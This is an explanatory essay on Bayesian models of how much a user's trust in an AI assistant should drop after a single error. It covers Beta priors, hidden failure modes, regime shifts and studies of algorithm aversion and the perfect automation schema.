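# When one rare error justifies a sharp loss of trust: hidden failure modes, regime shifts and heavy tails

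## What one error should do to trust when trials are independent

People who use an AI system repeatedly come to expect a certain quality of answer from it. A single conspicuous mistake can lower that expectation far more than any single good answer raised it. Whether this reaction is reasonable depends on what the person has reason to believe about how the errors arise. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction have often treated it as a flaw in reasoning, on the ground that one failure among many successes is weak evidence about a system's general quality. Bayesian probability theory, the standard account of how evidence should change belief, can be used to calculate how far trust should fall after an error.

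Suppose an assistant answers 99 questions correctly, then says that water boils at 40 degrees Celsius at sea level. If every answer carries the same risk of failure, the user's estimate of the chance that the next answer is correct should fall by about one percentage point.

### Trust as an expected error rate

Researchers have defined trust as a belief, an attitude and a behaviour, as Guo and Yang (2020) note in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. Guo and Yang follow Lee and See in treating it as an attitude, the sense that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Because belief, attitude and behaviour can differ, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured them separately in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants each worked through 30 trials with a simulated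 AI assistant. On every trial, participants chose whether to let the AI answer, then stated on a scale from 0 to 100 how likely it was to get the next trial right, and rated how far they trusted the system and felt able to rely on it.

From here on, trust means a belief about how likely an answer is to be correct. That belief does not by itself determine how someone feels or what they do. Someone may put the chance of a correct answer at 98 per cent and still feel uneasy. Someone else may keep using a tool they rate at 70 per cent because the alternative is worse, or abandon one they rate at 98 per cent because a single failure would be ruinous. A learner's *expected error rate* is the probability they assign to the next trial failing, averaged over everything they still think possible. Their estimated reliability is one minus that rate.

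### The update, step by step

A learner's probability for a hypothesis before some piece of evidence arrives is the *prior*. The *likelihood* is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis were true, and the *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in. For two competing hypotheses, Bayes' rule takes a simple form in odds:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

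The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose the learner knows that the assistant is either a good product that errs once in 100 answers or a poor one that errs once in 10, and starts at even odds. An error is ten times more probable from the poor product (0.10 against 0.01), so it multiplies the odds in favour of "poor" by 10. A correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of "good" by only 1.1 (0.99 against 0.90), but 99 correct answers multiply them by 1.1 to the power 99, or about 12,500. If an error follows those 99 correct answers, the odds in favour of the good product fall from about 12,500:1 to 1,250:1. The expected error rate rises from 1.001 to 1.007 per cent, which no user would notice.

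The *independent-trial model* assumes only that every answer fails with the same unknown probability, p, independently of the others. The learner usually isn't given two candidate rates, so p could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Uncertainty about p is usually described with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. A learner whose belief is Beta(a, b) reasons as if they had already seen a failures and b successes, called pseudocounts, and their expected error rate is a/(a + b). Each new failure adds one to a, and each new success adds one to b.

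The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), represents having no opinion about p. It treats every value as equally probable, so the expected error rate is one half. The 99 correct answers form a *clean record*, the run of error-free trials before the error in question. For a given p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p) to the power 99. Multiplying the prior by this likelihood gives Beta(1, 100), with an expected error rate of 1/101, or 0.99 per cent. When the assistant then gives the absurd boiling point, the belief becomes Beta(2, 100) and the expected error rate rises to 2/102, or 1.96 per cent. Estimated reliability falls from 99.0 to 98.0 per cent.

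The fall is small because the learner had never concluded that the assistant was infallible. An assistant with a true error rate of 1 in 100 has a 37 per cent chance of giving 99 error-free answers in a row, so an error on the hundredth trial is well within what the learner already thought possible. Still, this one-point fall in reliability means that the expected error rate has almost doubled. That matters little to a user who reads every answer with some care, but a firm that sends the assistant's next 1,000 answers straight to customers should now plan for about 20 bad ones instead of 10.

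The general rule takes a few lines. Let N be the total weight of evidence, a + b, counting both imagined and real trials, and let R be the current estimated reliability, b/N. An error leaves b alone and raises N by one, so the new reliability is b/(N + 1). The drop is therefore

b/N − b/(N + 1) = b/(N(N + 1)) = R/(N + 1)

With N at 101 and R at 100/101, that comes to 0.97 percentage points. The experiment by Biswas and colleagues uses the same formula, in other notation, as its benchmark. Each update equals the outcome (1 or 0) minus the current belief, all divided by the number of trials so far plus the weight of the prior, which they call its stickiness.

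A correct answer raises reliability by (1 − R)/(N + 1). At 99 per cent reliability this is one hundredth of the drop that an error causes, and the learner needs 100 more correct answers to bring the expected error rate back to 1/101. An ideal Bayesian's trust is therefore also slow to build and quick to lose whenever trust is high, so this pattern alone is not a sign of bias. The size of the drop, which depends on N, could be.

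| Clean trials before the error | Expected error rate before | Expected error rate after | Fall in reliability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 9 | 9.1% | 16.7% | 7.6 |
| 99 | 0.99% | 1.96% | 0.97 |
| 999 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.10 |

A learner with little evidence has a small N, so a single error can justify a large drop in trust, even if the learner was confident beforehand. Suppose a new user has heard good things about the assistant and expects it to be right 95 per cent of the time, but that expectation has a total weight of only one trial. A single error takes this user from 95 to 47.5 per cent. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with an urn of red and blue balls. Two people both expect a third of the balls to be red. One holds Beta(0.25, 0.5), which amounts to thinking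 that the urn is nearly all one colour and probably blue, while the other holds Beta(2, 4). By Bayes' rule, after drawing one red ball, the first person should expect 71 per cent red (the paper prints 74, which is an error) and the second 43 per cent.

An observer who sees only the size of someone's drop in trust therefore cannot tell whether it was too large, because that also depends on the weight of the person's prior. Biswas and colleagues obtained this weight by asking participants, before each task, what they would believe if the AI's next answer turned out wrong and if it turned out right. If a participant at 80 per cent says that one wrong answer would take them to 72, the drop is 8 points, and solving 0.80/(N + 1) = 0.08 gives a prior worth nine trials. The method is fragile, since many people give answers that fit no prior. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026),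 a reanalysis of the same data, fell back on an assumed weight of 10 for 216 of the 720 blocks of trials.

For the user who has seen 99 clean answers, N exceeds 99 however weak their prior was, so under any Beta prior the first error lowers trust by less than one percentage point. A mixture model, which spreads probability over a few distinct kinds of system, can produce a larger drop, and the next section covers it.

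### Base-rate neglect and two mistakes that resemble it

If the user's trust falls by 20 points anyway, the obvious diagnosis is *base-rate neglect*, which means giving prior odds, here the system's record, less weight than Bayes' rule requires. The idea goes back to *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1972), in which participants read short personality sketches of individuals from a group of engineers and lawyers. Some participants were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch describes an engineer should be 5.44 times higher in the first case (7/3 divided by 3/7), whatever the sketch contains. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge by how well the sketch fits their picture of an engineer, with little or no regard for the proportions.

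The economist David Grether turned this into something measurable. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule turns the product into a sum, and each term can then carry its own coefficient:

ln(posterior odds) = α + c · ln(likelihood ratio) + d · ln(prior odds)

Bayes' rule is the case where c and d both equal 1 and α equals 0. Base-rate neglect means d is below 1, and when d is 0 the prior has no effect. Grether's subjects saw six draws from one of two populations and guessed which one the draws came from. They knew that the prior chance of the first population was a third, a half or two thirds. *Bayes rule as a descriptive model* reports that inexperienced or unpaid subjects neglected the prior, but that the evidence was less clear for the others.

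We can apply the equation to the two products above, where the record had built up odds of 12,500 to 1 for the good one. After the error, a learner with d at 1 puts the chance that the assistant is the poor product at less than one in a thousand and expects an error rate of 1.0 per cent. With d at 0.5, the chance is 8 per cent and the expected error rate is 1.7 per cent. With d at 0, the record has no weight and only the likelihood ratio of 10 counts, so the chance is 91 per cent and the expected error rate is 9.2 per cent.

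Two other mistakes can produce a similar fall in trust. The learner may give the record full weight but treat the error as stronger evidence than it is, which corresponds to a c above 1 in Grether's equation. Or the learner may judge by the proportion of correct answers and largely ignore how many there were, so that 9 out of 9 looks about as good as 99 out of 99.

In the Beta model, it is hard to tell from a single reaction whether a user gave the earlier record too little weight or the new error too much. Suppose a user began with the uniform prior, saw the 99 correct answers and the boiling-point error, and now expects one wrong answer in five. The user might have treated the 99 correct answers as if there had been only 7, which gives an expected error rate of 2/10. Or the user might have kept all 99 and counted the one error as 24, which gives 25/125, the same rate. Howe and colleagues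 state more generally that it is mathematically impossible to identify from one point estimate and one observation whether the prior or the likelihood is at fault.

Longer records help tell some of these apart. Someone who gives every record 7 per cent of its proper weight will treat 999 clean answers as about 70, and after one error will expect a failure rate near 3 per cent. Someone who ignores sample size will react to 999 exactly as to 99 and land at 20 per cent again. Telling whether people neglect the record or over-read the error takes richer data. Howe and colleagues had participants draw their beliefs as a histogram before and after seeing five chips from a bag, then estimated how much weight each person gave to the prior and to the new evidence. Most gave their own stated prior almost no weight, and they also gave the new evidence somewhat less weight than Bayes' rule prescribes.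 They neglected the prior less when the experimenters spelled it out.

If people read too much into failures but not successes, a longer record does not remove the bias. Guo and Yang's model of trust in robots adds more to the failure count for each failure than to the success count for each success. With their illustrative weights of 50 for a failure and 20 for a success, trust in a robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time settles at 78 per cent, however many trials the person sees.

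### The charge against users

The best-known evidence that people overreact to machine errors concerns statistical forecasting models and predates the general use of conversational assistants. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with the same basic design. In Study 1, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers and used eight facts about each of a set of real past students to predict how the student had ranked among classmates. The researchers told them that the admissions office had a statistical model that made the same predictions from the same facts, then randomly assigned them to four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts, one made 15 forecasts of their own, and one did both, all with feedback on the true results. A control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or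 the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

The model was the better choice in every group of every study. In Study 1 it would have earned participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own forecasts. In two further studies, 410 and 1,036 people recruited online ranked US states by airline passengers, and the model made about half as much error as they did. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it. Across all five studies, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and their own (or, in Study 4, another participant's), and the model did better for 83 per cent of them. These 741 people were still among the least likely to bet on it. Among only those who had seen the model do better, the effect held in three of the four studies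 and was not statistically significant in the fourth.

In Study 1, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 on a five-point scale among people who had not seen it perform and about 2.6 among those who had. Although the human forecaster made larger errors than the model, watching those errors significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one of four studies.

These numbers are weaker evidence of a neglected record than they first appear. The model's errors were frequent and large, averaging 22 or 23 percentiles in the business-school task. Participants also had no record to neglect, only a description of a sophisticated model put together by "thoughtful analysts". Those who had not seen the model perform guessed that it would come within 5 percentiles of the truth about 47 per cent of the time, while those who had seen only the model perform guessed 28 per cent. The model's earnings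 imply a true figure near 18 per cent, so people who watched it err were closer to the truth but still too generous. If the 15 forecasts they saw hit at that rate, a Bayesian whose prior was worth about nine forecasts would have moved from 47 to 28 per cent.

The comparison with the human forecaster is harder to excuse. People who watched only their own forecasts also lowered their estimate of their own accuracy, from 37 to 27 per cent, when the true figure was near 14. By the same calculation, their prior about themselves was worth about 20 forecasts, roughly twice the weight they gave their opinion of the model. That might be reasonable, since people have known their own judgment for longer, but they still bet on the worse forecaster. Even among people who reported equal confidence in both, most chose the human.

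The charge of overreaction is stronger for the assistant with 99 correct answers, because thin evidence no longer excuses a large loss of trust. Biswas and colleagues summarise the literature as showing that a few visible errors can depress trust "beyond what Bayesian updating would suggest". Here, Bayesian updating allows a drop of up to one percentage point, so a learner who loses more trust than that has discounted the record or inflated the error. The user may then go back to a search engine or a colleague with a worse record and make more mistakes as a result. Later experiments with generative tools report milder reactions in some settings. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had seen one, three and five errors in ten tasks bid an average of 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively, to use a tool.

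The one-point limit depends on assumptions that a count of right and wrong answers does not establish. The assistant must have a single error rate that stays the same across questions, subjects and software changes. Its answers must fail independently, so that the boiling-point error raises the expected chance of another error only by raising the estimate of that rate. The user must start with a smooth spread of belief over the possible rates. The calculation also counts every error as one failure, whether it is a misplaced comma or a claim that water boils at 40 degrees. On those assumptions, a user who now expects one wrong answer in five has reacted as if 92 of the 99 correct answers had never happened.

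## Hidden failure modes present from the start

The one-point limit came from the Beta prior, which spreads belief smoothly over every possible error rate. But some products' error rates fall into separate groups. Suppose a supplier installs the assistant at 1,000 firms, and at 50 of them a faulty setup makes it draw on a corrupt reference file. A good copy gets one answer in 1,000 wrong, and a bad copy gets one in five wrong. Because the screen looks the same everywhere, a firm can find out which copy it has only by watching the answers.

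A bad copy is the simplest kind of *hidden failure mode*, a fault that is present from the first day, cannot be seen directly, and makes the system err far more often than its record suggests. Each copy still fits the independent-trial model, and only the prior differs. It is a mixture with all of its probability on two kinds of system instead of a smooth curve.

### Odds after a clean record and one error

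Call the two kinds sound and faulty, with error rates pG and pB (for good and bad), and let w be the prior probability of "faulty". Before any answers arrive, the odds of "faulty" are w/(1 − w). As with the good and poor products of the previous section, each answer multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is (1 − pB)/(1 − pG) for a correct answer and pB/pG for an error. After n correct answers and one error,

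odds of "faulty" = w/(1 − w) × pB/pG × ((1 − pB)/(1 − pG))^n

If these odds give a probability q of "faulty", the expected error rate is q × pB + (1 − q) × pG.

For the 1,000 firms, w is 5 per cent, pB is 20 per cent and pG is 0.1 per cent. An error therefore multiplies the odds of "faulty" by 200, while each correct answer reduces them by about a fifth.

Suppose the first answer is the absurd boiling point. Of the 50 firms with faulty copies, 10 will get a wrong first answer, and of the 950 with sound copies, about one (0.95) will. By Bayes' rule, a firm that sees an error on its first trial therefore has a 91 per cent chance of holding a faulty copy. The error rate it should expect from its copy rises from 1.1 to 18.3 per cent, so its trust falls by 17 points after a single mistake.

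After an error, the probability of "faulty" can also be updated in one step, by multiplying it by pB divided by the current expected error rate (here a factor of about 18). *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) uses a continuous-time version of this rule for companies that try out a new technology whose failure rate is either high or low. In its example, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries in its A350 after incidents in which lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787. The paper is mainly about when companies should stop trying the technology, but their belief about it behaves like the firm's belief about the machine. It improves slowly while nothing breaks and worsens sharply at a breakdown.

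### What a clean record does to the same error

The error looks quite different if it comes later. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a learner with a Beta prior worth just under five trials, chosen so that it starts from the same expected error rate and reacts identically to an error on the first trial.

| Clean trials before the error | Expected error rate before | Probability of "faulty" after | Expected error rate after | Expected error rate after, matched Beta prior |
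|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 91% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| 5 | 0.44% | 78% | 15.5% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 0.21% | 53% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 0.11% | 11% | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| 50 | 0.10% | 0.02% | 0.10% | 1.9% |

Counting firms again shows why the probability of "faulty" falls so sharply. A faulty copy has only about a 1 per cent chance of giving 20 answers without a mistake, so on average only 0.58 of the 50 faulty copies will still have a clean record, compared with 931 of the sound ones. On the next trial, these faulty copies produce 0.12 errors on average and the sound ones 0.93, so an error now probably comes from a sound copy, which gives one bad answer in 1,000. After 50 clean answers, practically no faulty copies still have a clean record, and one error gives the firm almost no reason to think its copy is faulty.

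The two-type learner is more suspicious than the Beta learner for the first dozen or so trials and far less suspicious after that. By the fiftieth clean answer, believing that faulty copies exist justifies almost no loss of trust. Someone who suspects a hidden fault is therefore not always quicker to react.

An error leaves the two types at even odds when the clean record has length

n = ln(w/(1 − w) × pB/pG) / ln((1 − pG)/(1 − pB))

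which is 10.6 here, or about 11 clean trials. The prior weight w enters only through a logarithm. A trusting firm that starts with w at 1 per cent reaches the crossing point after about 3 clean answers, and a deeply suspicious one that starts at even odds reaches it after 24. The two firms disagree enormously at the outset, but another 21 correct answers are enough to make up the difference. Where w does matter is at the very start. If only one copy in 1,000 were faulty, an error on the first answer would leave a 17 per cent chance of a faulty copy instead of 91.

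After 99 correct answers, the boiling-point error leaves a chance of about three in a billion that the assistant is one of the copies that fail on one answer in five, so this mixture does not justify a sharp loss of trust. It takes a cluster of errors to make a faulty copy likely. After 50 correct answers, a second error straight after the first raises the probability that the assistant is faulty to 3 per cent, and a third raises it to 86 per cent.

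### If the sound type never fails

The formula divides by zero when pG is zero. A sound system then never fails, so a single error makes the learner certain that the system is faulty, however long its clean record. Keller and Rady call such breakdowns *conclusive*, and call them *inconclusive* when a good machine also fails occasionally. With the other numbers unchanged, one conclusive error raises the expected error rate to 20 per cent, whether it follows 50 clean answers or 5,000.

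A pG of exactly zero may not be justified. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, study a prior of this kind for software that has passed a long series of tests, with a positive probability that the program has no faults. They find this prior implausible in many fields, though perhaps reasonable for simple programs written to very strict standards, including some safety-critical software. They also warn that a probability of zero is a very strong statement, because no amount of evidence can change it. Such a prior might be reasonable for a pocket calculator, but hardly for a system that answers open questions in ordinary language, since even a sound one will sometimes misread a question.

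Giving that possibility even a small probability undoes most of the effect. Suppose the learner thinks that 94.9 per cent of copies are perfect, 5 per cent fail on one answer in five, and 0.1 per cent are nearly perfect, failing once in 1,000 answers. After 50 clean answers and an error, the learner rules out the perfect type, as before. But the nearly perfect type is now more than six times as probable as the faulty one, so the expected error rate is 2.7 per cent instead of 20 per cent.

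A tiny positive pG doesn't justify sharp distrust after a long record either. Each tenfold cut in pG adds only about ten clean trials to the record length at which one error leaves even odds that the copy is sound. If sound copies failed once in a million answers, that length would be 42 trials. For the boiling-point error to leave even odds after 99 correct answers, sound copies would have to fail fewer than three times in a trillion.

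The learner may also be unsure how often a faulty system fails. Bertolino and Strigini spread the rest of their probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a failure rate between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 is as likely as one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. They work through only the case where every test succeeds, but their approach extends to a failure. If one follows T successful tests, it rules out the fault-free program and leaves an expected failure rate of about 1/(T + 2), or 1.9 per cent when T is 50. The learner is now certain that the program contains a fault, but expects it to show rarely, because a frequent fault would probably have appeared during the 50 tests.

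If trials are independent, a user whose trust falls sharply after a long good record must have thought that record very improbable, whatever their prior. Take the user from the earlier example who, after 99 correct answers and one error, expects one wrong answer in five. The order of independent trials carries no information, so this user should hold the same belief if the error had come first. A correct answer can never raise the expected error rate, so in that case the user would have expected at least one wrong answer in five before each of the 99 correct answers. They therefore gave a run of 99 correct answers after an error a chance of at most 0.8 to the power 99, about one in four billion. They must have thought the sequence they actually saw at least as improbable, whereas a learner with the uniform prior gave it a chance of about one in 10,000. A user whose beliefs almost ruled out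 what happened has good reason to question those beliefs, including the belief that the trials were independent.

### Faults that seldom show

A long clean record rules out only faults that would have shown up during it. If a faulty copy fails on 1 per cent of answers and a sound one on 0.01 per cent, with w, the prior probability of a faulty copy, still at 5 per cent, the likelihood ratio of an error is 100, half what it was. But each correct answer now lowers the odds that the copy is faulty by only 1 per cent, so fifty clean answers reduce them by less than half. An error would then leave a 76 per cent chance that the copy is faulty. The crossing point, where an error leaves even odds, comes after 167 clean answers.

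When both error rates are small, the record can't settle anything until it is long compared with 1/pB, the average wait for an error. Fifty answers are ten times that wait if a copy fails on one answer in five, but only half of it if the copy fails on one in a hundred. Bertolino and Strigini find the same dependence in software testing, where *testability* is the chance that a faulty program fails a test. By their formula, a program that has a 10 per cent prior chance of being fault-free, and whose faults would show at least once in a million runs, is about 87 per cent likely to be fault-free after a million successful tests. A program that starts at 50 per cent, but whose faults might show as rarely as once in a hundred trillion runs, reaches only about 64 per cent.

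In this case, one error after a respectable record rightly convinces the learner that something is wrong with the system, but it has a much smaller effect on their trust. The expected error rate rises from 0.04 to 0.8 per cent, a smaller loss of estimated reliability than in the Beta model after 99 correct answers. In a two-type mixture, the expected error rate can never rise above pB, however strong the evidence, and pB is now 1 per cent.

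However, the expected error rate is now about nineteen times what it was at the start. The firm that sends 1,000 answers straight to customers expected fewer than one to be bad and should now expect seven or eight.

Much of the disagreement about whether people overreact to errors could come from mixing up these two measures. "I now think it is twenty times as likely to be wrong" and "I now think it is wrong a fifth of the time" can both sound like a collapse of trust. In the first mixture, the largest relative rise, about fiftyfold, comes after 10 or 11 clean answers, while the largest absolute rise comes on the first trial. Researchers cannot distinguish the two if they only ask people to rate their loss of trust on a seven-point scale.

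### Slow rises and sudden falls

In both mixtures, as in the Beta model, each correct answer adds a little trust and an error removes a lot. This follows from a general property of Bayesian belief. The average of the beliefs a learner might hold after the next answer, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the belief they hold today. If they expected the next answer to raise their trust on average, they would already have grounds to trust more now. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* applies this to a confident person, who should expect many small gains in belief, because it is already near its ceiling, and a small chance of one large loss.

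The firm assigns a 5 per cent probability to "faulty" before the first answer. If the answer is right, which has a probability of 98.9 per cent, that figure falls by 0.96 points to 4.04 per cent. If the answer is wrong, which has a probability of 1.1 per cent, the figure rises by 86.3 points to 91.3 per cent. The fall and the rise each come to 0.945 points when multiplied by their probabilities, so the expected change is zero.

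The same balance means that, for estimated reliability R, the fall after an error must be R/(1 − R) times the rise after a correct answer, or 90 times for the firm's first trial. This ratio holds for any prior, smooth or lumpy. For a given R, the prior affects only the size of the two changes.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that people lowered their trust in an automated aid more after a failure than they raised it after a success, and notes that earlier studies had found the same when successes far outnumbered failures. In one of those studies, participants saw one or two failures among 20 successes. At that reliability, roughly 91 to 95 per cent, a Bayesian's trust should fall ten to twenty times as much after a failure as it rises after a success, so the asymmetry is not evidence of bias. But the two changes should be equal when a person thinks the aid is right half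 the time, and below that point a success should change their trust more than a failure. A model with a fixed weight for failures and a smaller fixed weight for successes, such as Guo and Yang's, breaks this rule.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses the martingale property to test whether people update rationally, without needing to know what they ought to believe. It measures movement by adding up the squared changes in a person's probability for a claim, and uncertainty as the probability times one minus the probability, which is greatest at one half. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever process generates the evidence. This holds for the firm's first trial even though an error raises the firm's uncertainty about its copy from 0.048 to 0.079, because correct answers are far more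 frequent and reduce it. When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found 20 per cent more movement than reduction in uncertainty.

The property also limits how often large falls in trust can happen. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a Bayesian who thinks something 5 per cent likely has at most a 5 per cent chance of becoming certain of it. By the same reasoning, if all 1,000 firms began at 5 per cent, at most 55 should ever come to think it 91 per cent probable that their copy is faulty. One firm's collapse of trust is therefore compatible with perfect reasoning, but the same collapse at 200 firms would not be if their copies were independent draws from the supplier's stock.

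Contrary to the usual criticism, there is some reason to expect people to lose too little trust after an error. A correct answer here is a weak signal that the system is sound, with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, while an error is a strong signal that it is faulty, with a ratio of 200. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes in its title how people tend to respond to such evidence. Users who respond this way would grow too confident over the first few correct answers and then, if an error came early, lose too little of that confidence. In the mixture, a user who put the probability of "faulty" at 60 per cent after an error on the first trial would be 31 points too low, although an observer would probably call the drop in trust dramatic.

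### Machines as either perfect or broken

Psychologists who study automation have long suspected that people's beliefs about machines take roughly this two-type form. In three experiments, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) had nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma work on a visual detection task, and compared their reliance on automated and human aids. The students favoured the automated aids in their self-reports, but in practice they were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one. The researchers explained this gap by assuming that people have a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines will perform without fault. *The role of trust in automation reliance* reports that students who searched slides of terrain for a camouflaged soldier initially considered their automated aid trustworthy and reliable, which at least fits the schema's high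 initial expectations.

In *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015) tried to measure the schema directly, with separate questions about high expectations and all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation works perfectly or not at all. In two studies, participants answered the questions, worked with imperfect aids and reported their trust. All-or-none thinking was associated with larger falls in trust after the aid's errors, but high expectations were not.

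In the mixture, high expectations correspond to a small w, and all-or-none thinking to a wide gap between pG and pB. Widening the gap makes an early error more damaging to trust, but raising expectations has no such clear effect. If w falls from 5 to 1 per cent in the example, a first-trial error lowers estimated reliability by 13 points instead of 17, because the firm has more reason to think the error was bad luck. If the error is conclusive, the same change in w makes the drop slightly larger, 19.8 points instead of 19, because trust starts higher and ends at the same level. A Bayesian with a two-type prior would therefore show about the pattern that Huber and colleagues found. However, their result is a correlation across people, which a general dislike of faulty machines could also produce.

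The evidence that ordinary users expect automation to be near perfect and treat any error as a sign that it is broken, a belief called the "perfect automation schema", is thinner than the frequent appeals to it suggest. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) gave the questions used to measure the schema to 475 online workers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score was 2.65 for high expectations and 2.70 for all-or-none beliefs, such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken", so respondents leaned slightly towards disagreement. Answers within each scale were not consistent enough, the two-part structure fitted poorly, and the two scales correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.05 and 0.38 in the 2015 samples. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues later wrote a more consistent set of questions, but it predicted people's trust only about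 as well as the old set did. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) still offers the schema as a possible reason why people underrate imperfect aids, while *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) notes that recent research has contradicted it.

Even if some users firmly hold this schema, it justifies less loss of trust than one might think. Someone who believes that a broken machine gets 90 per cent of its answers wrong, with the sound type and the 5 per cent weight as before, should be 98 per cent sure that the machine is broken if its first answer is wrong. But such a machine almost never gets two answers right in a row, so an error after two correct answers leaves the chance that it is broken at 32 per cent, and an error after three leaves it under 5 per cent. If a broken machine always fails, as the schema literally implies, one correct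 answer shows that the machine was not broken from the start. The more often a broken machine is assumed to fail, the fewer correct answers it takes to rule it out. A user who has had 99 good answers from an assistant and takes its first mistake to mean that it is broken can be reasoning correctly only if they think it may have broken recently.

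## Systems that may have changed since the record was built

An assistant can break after months of good service. Its supplier may install an update that replaces a good reference file with a corrupt one, or send requests to a badly configured server. The user's 99 good answers then came from the system before it changed, so they are poor evidence about the next answer. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2013) gives the example of a change of government, after which past tax rates may no longer help to predict future ones.

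A *regime shift* is a change, at an unknown time, in the process that produces the errors. The *hazard rate*, h, is the probability per trial that a shift occurs. In the previous section, each firm's copy was sound or faulty from the first day and never changed. Suppose instead that a sound copy has a 1 per cent chance of turning faulty between one answer and the next, and that a faulty copy never recovers. The error rates are still 0.1 per cent for a sound copy and 20 per cent for a faulty one.

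### Two steps after every answer

The copy's condition is now a hidden state that can switch between trials, so the firm has to do two things after each answer. The first is the update it made before: it multiplies the odds of "faulty" by 200 after an error, or by about 0.8 after a correct answer. This gives w′, the probability that the copy was faulty when it produced that answer. But a copy that was sound then may have turned faulty since, so before the next trial the firm raises the probability to

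w′ + (1 − w′) × h

Foucault and Meyniel (2024), in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, describe the same cycle but begin it with the possible switch.

A firm that starts with a 5 per cent probability of "faulty" and sees a correct answer lowers it to 4.04 per cent, as it did when types were fixed. It then adds 1 per cent of the remaining 95.96, which brings the probability back to 5.00. The allowance for a switch cancels what the correct answer had gained. The same thing happens after the next correct answer and the one after that. Setting the odds before and after a full cycle equal gives the level at which they settle during a clean record:

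odds of "faulty" = h / ((1 − h) − (1 − pB)/(1 − pG))

Here that is 0.053, a probability of 5.02 per cent. The starting point hardly matters. A firm that inspected its copy on the first day and found it sound would put the probability that it is now broken at 4.4 per cent after ten correct answers, and a firm that began at even odds would put it at 6.2 per cent after twenty. The figure settles at about 5 per cent because shifts arrive once in 100 trials and a newly broken copy takes five trials on average to produce its first error. At any moment, then, roughly 5 per cent of the copies with clean records are broken.

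An error on trial 1,000, after 999 correct answers, therefore has almost the same effect as an error on trial 1. It raises the probability that the system is faulty to 91 per cent and the expected error rate from 1.1 to 18.3 per cent. When the system's type was fixed, the same error left the probability of "faulty" with 95 zeros after the decimal point.

The order of the outcomes now matters. If the error had come first and 999 correct answers had followed, the firm would be back at 5 per cent. If the trials were independent, order would be irrelevant, and the user who expects one wrong answer in five after the boiling-point mistake would have to have thought their own experience almost impossible. With a 1 per cent hazard rate, that user's estimate is only slightly too high.

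The loss of trust is also easier to reverse than it looks, because twelve correct answers in a row after the error would bring the probability that the firm's copy is faulty below one half. A second error straight after the first would instead make the firm practically certain of the fault.

### How rare shifts can be before the error stops mattering

The conclusion depends heavily on the hazard rate, h. Each row of the table assumes a different value of h, a clean record long enough for the odds to settle, and then one error.

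| Hazard rate | Probability of "faulty" before the error | Probability of "faulty" after | Expected error rate before | Expected error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 25% | 99% | 5.1% | 19.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.0% | 91% | 1.1% | 18.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.50% | 50% | 0.20% | 10.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 9% | 0.11% | 1.9% |
| Never | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Let h be the rate at which sound copies become faulty, and let pG and pB be the error rates of sound and faulty copies. If h is much smaller than pB, the odds that a copy is faulty when it makes an error after a long clean record are close to h/pG. Each shift eventually leads to one first error, so first errors from newly faulty copies arrive at the rate h, while chance errors from sound copies arrive at the rate pG. The error probably means a shift if shifts are ten times as common as chance errors,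 and probably doesn't if they are ten times rarer.

A sharp drop in trust is therefore easiest to justify for a system that almost never errs while it is working. If a sound assistant errs once in 100 answers instead of once in 1,000, and the hazard rate is still 1 in 1,000, the probability that the assistant is faulty after an error is only 9 per cent, compared with even odds before. The expected error rate rises from 1.1 to 2.8 per cent.

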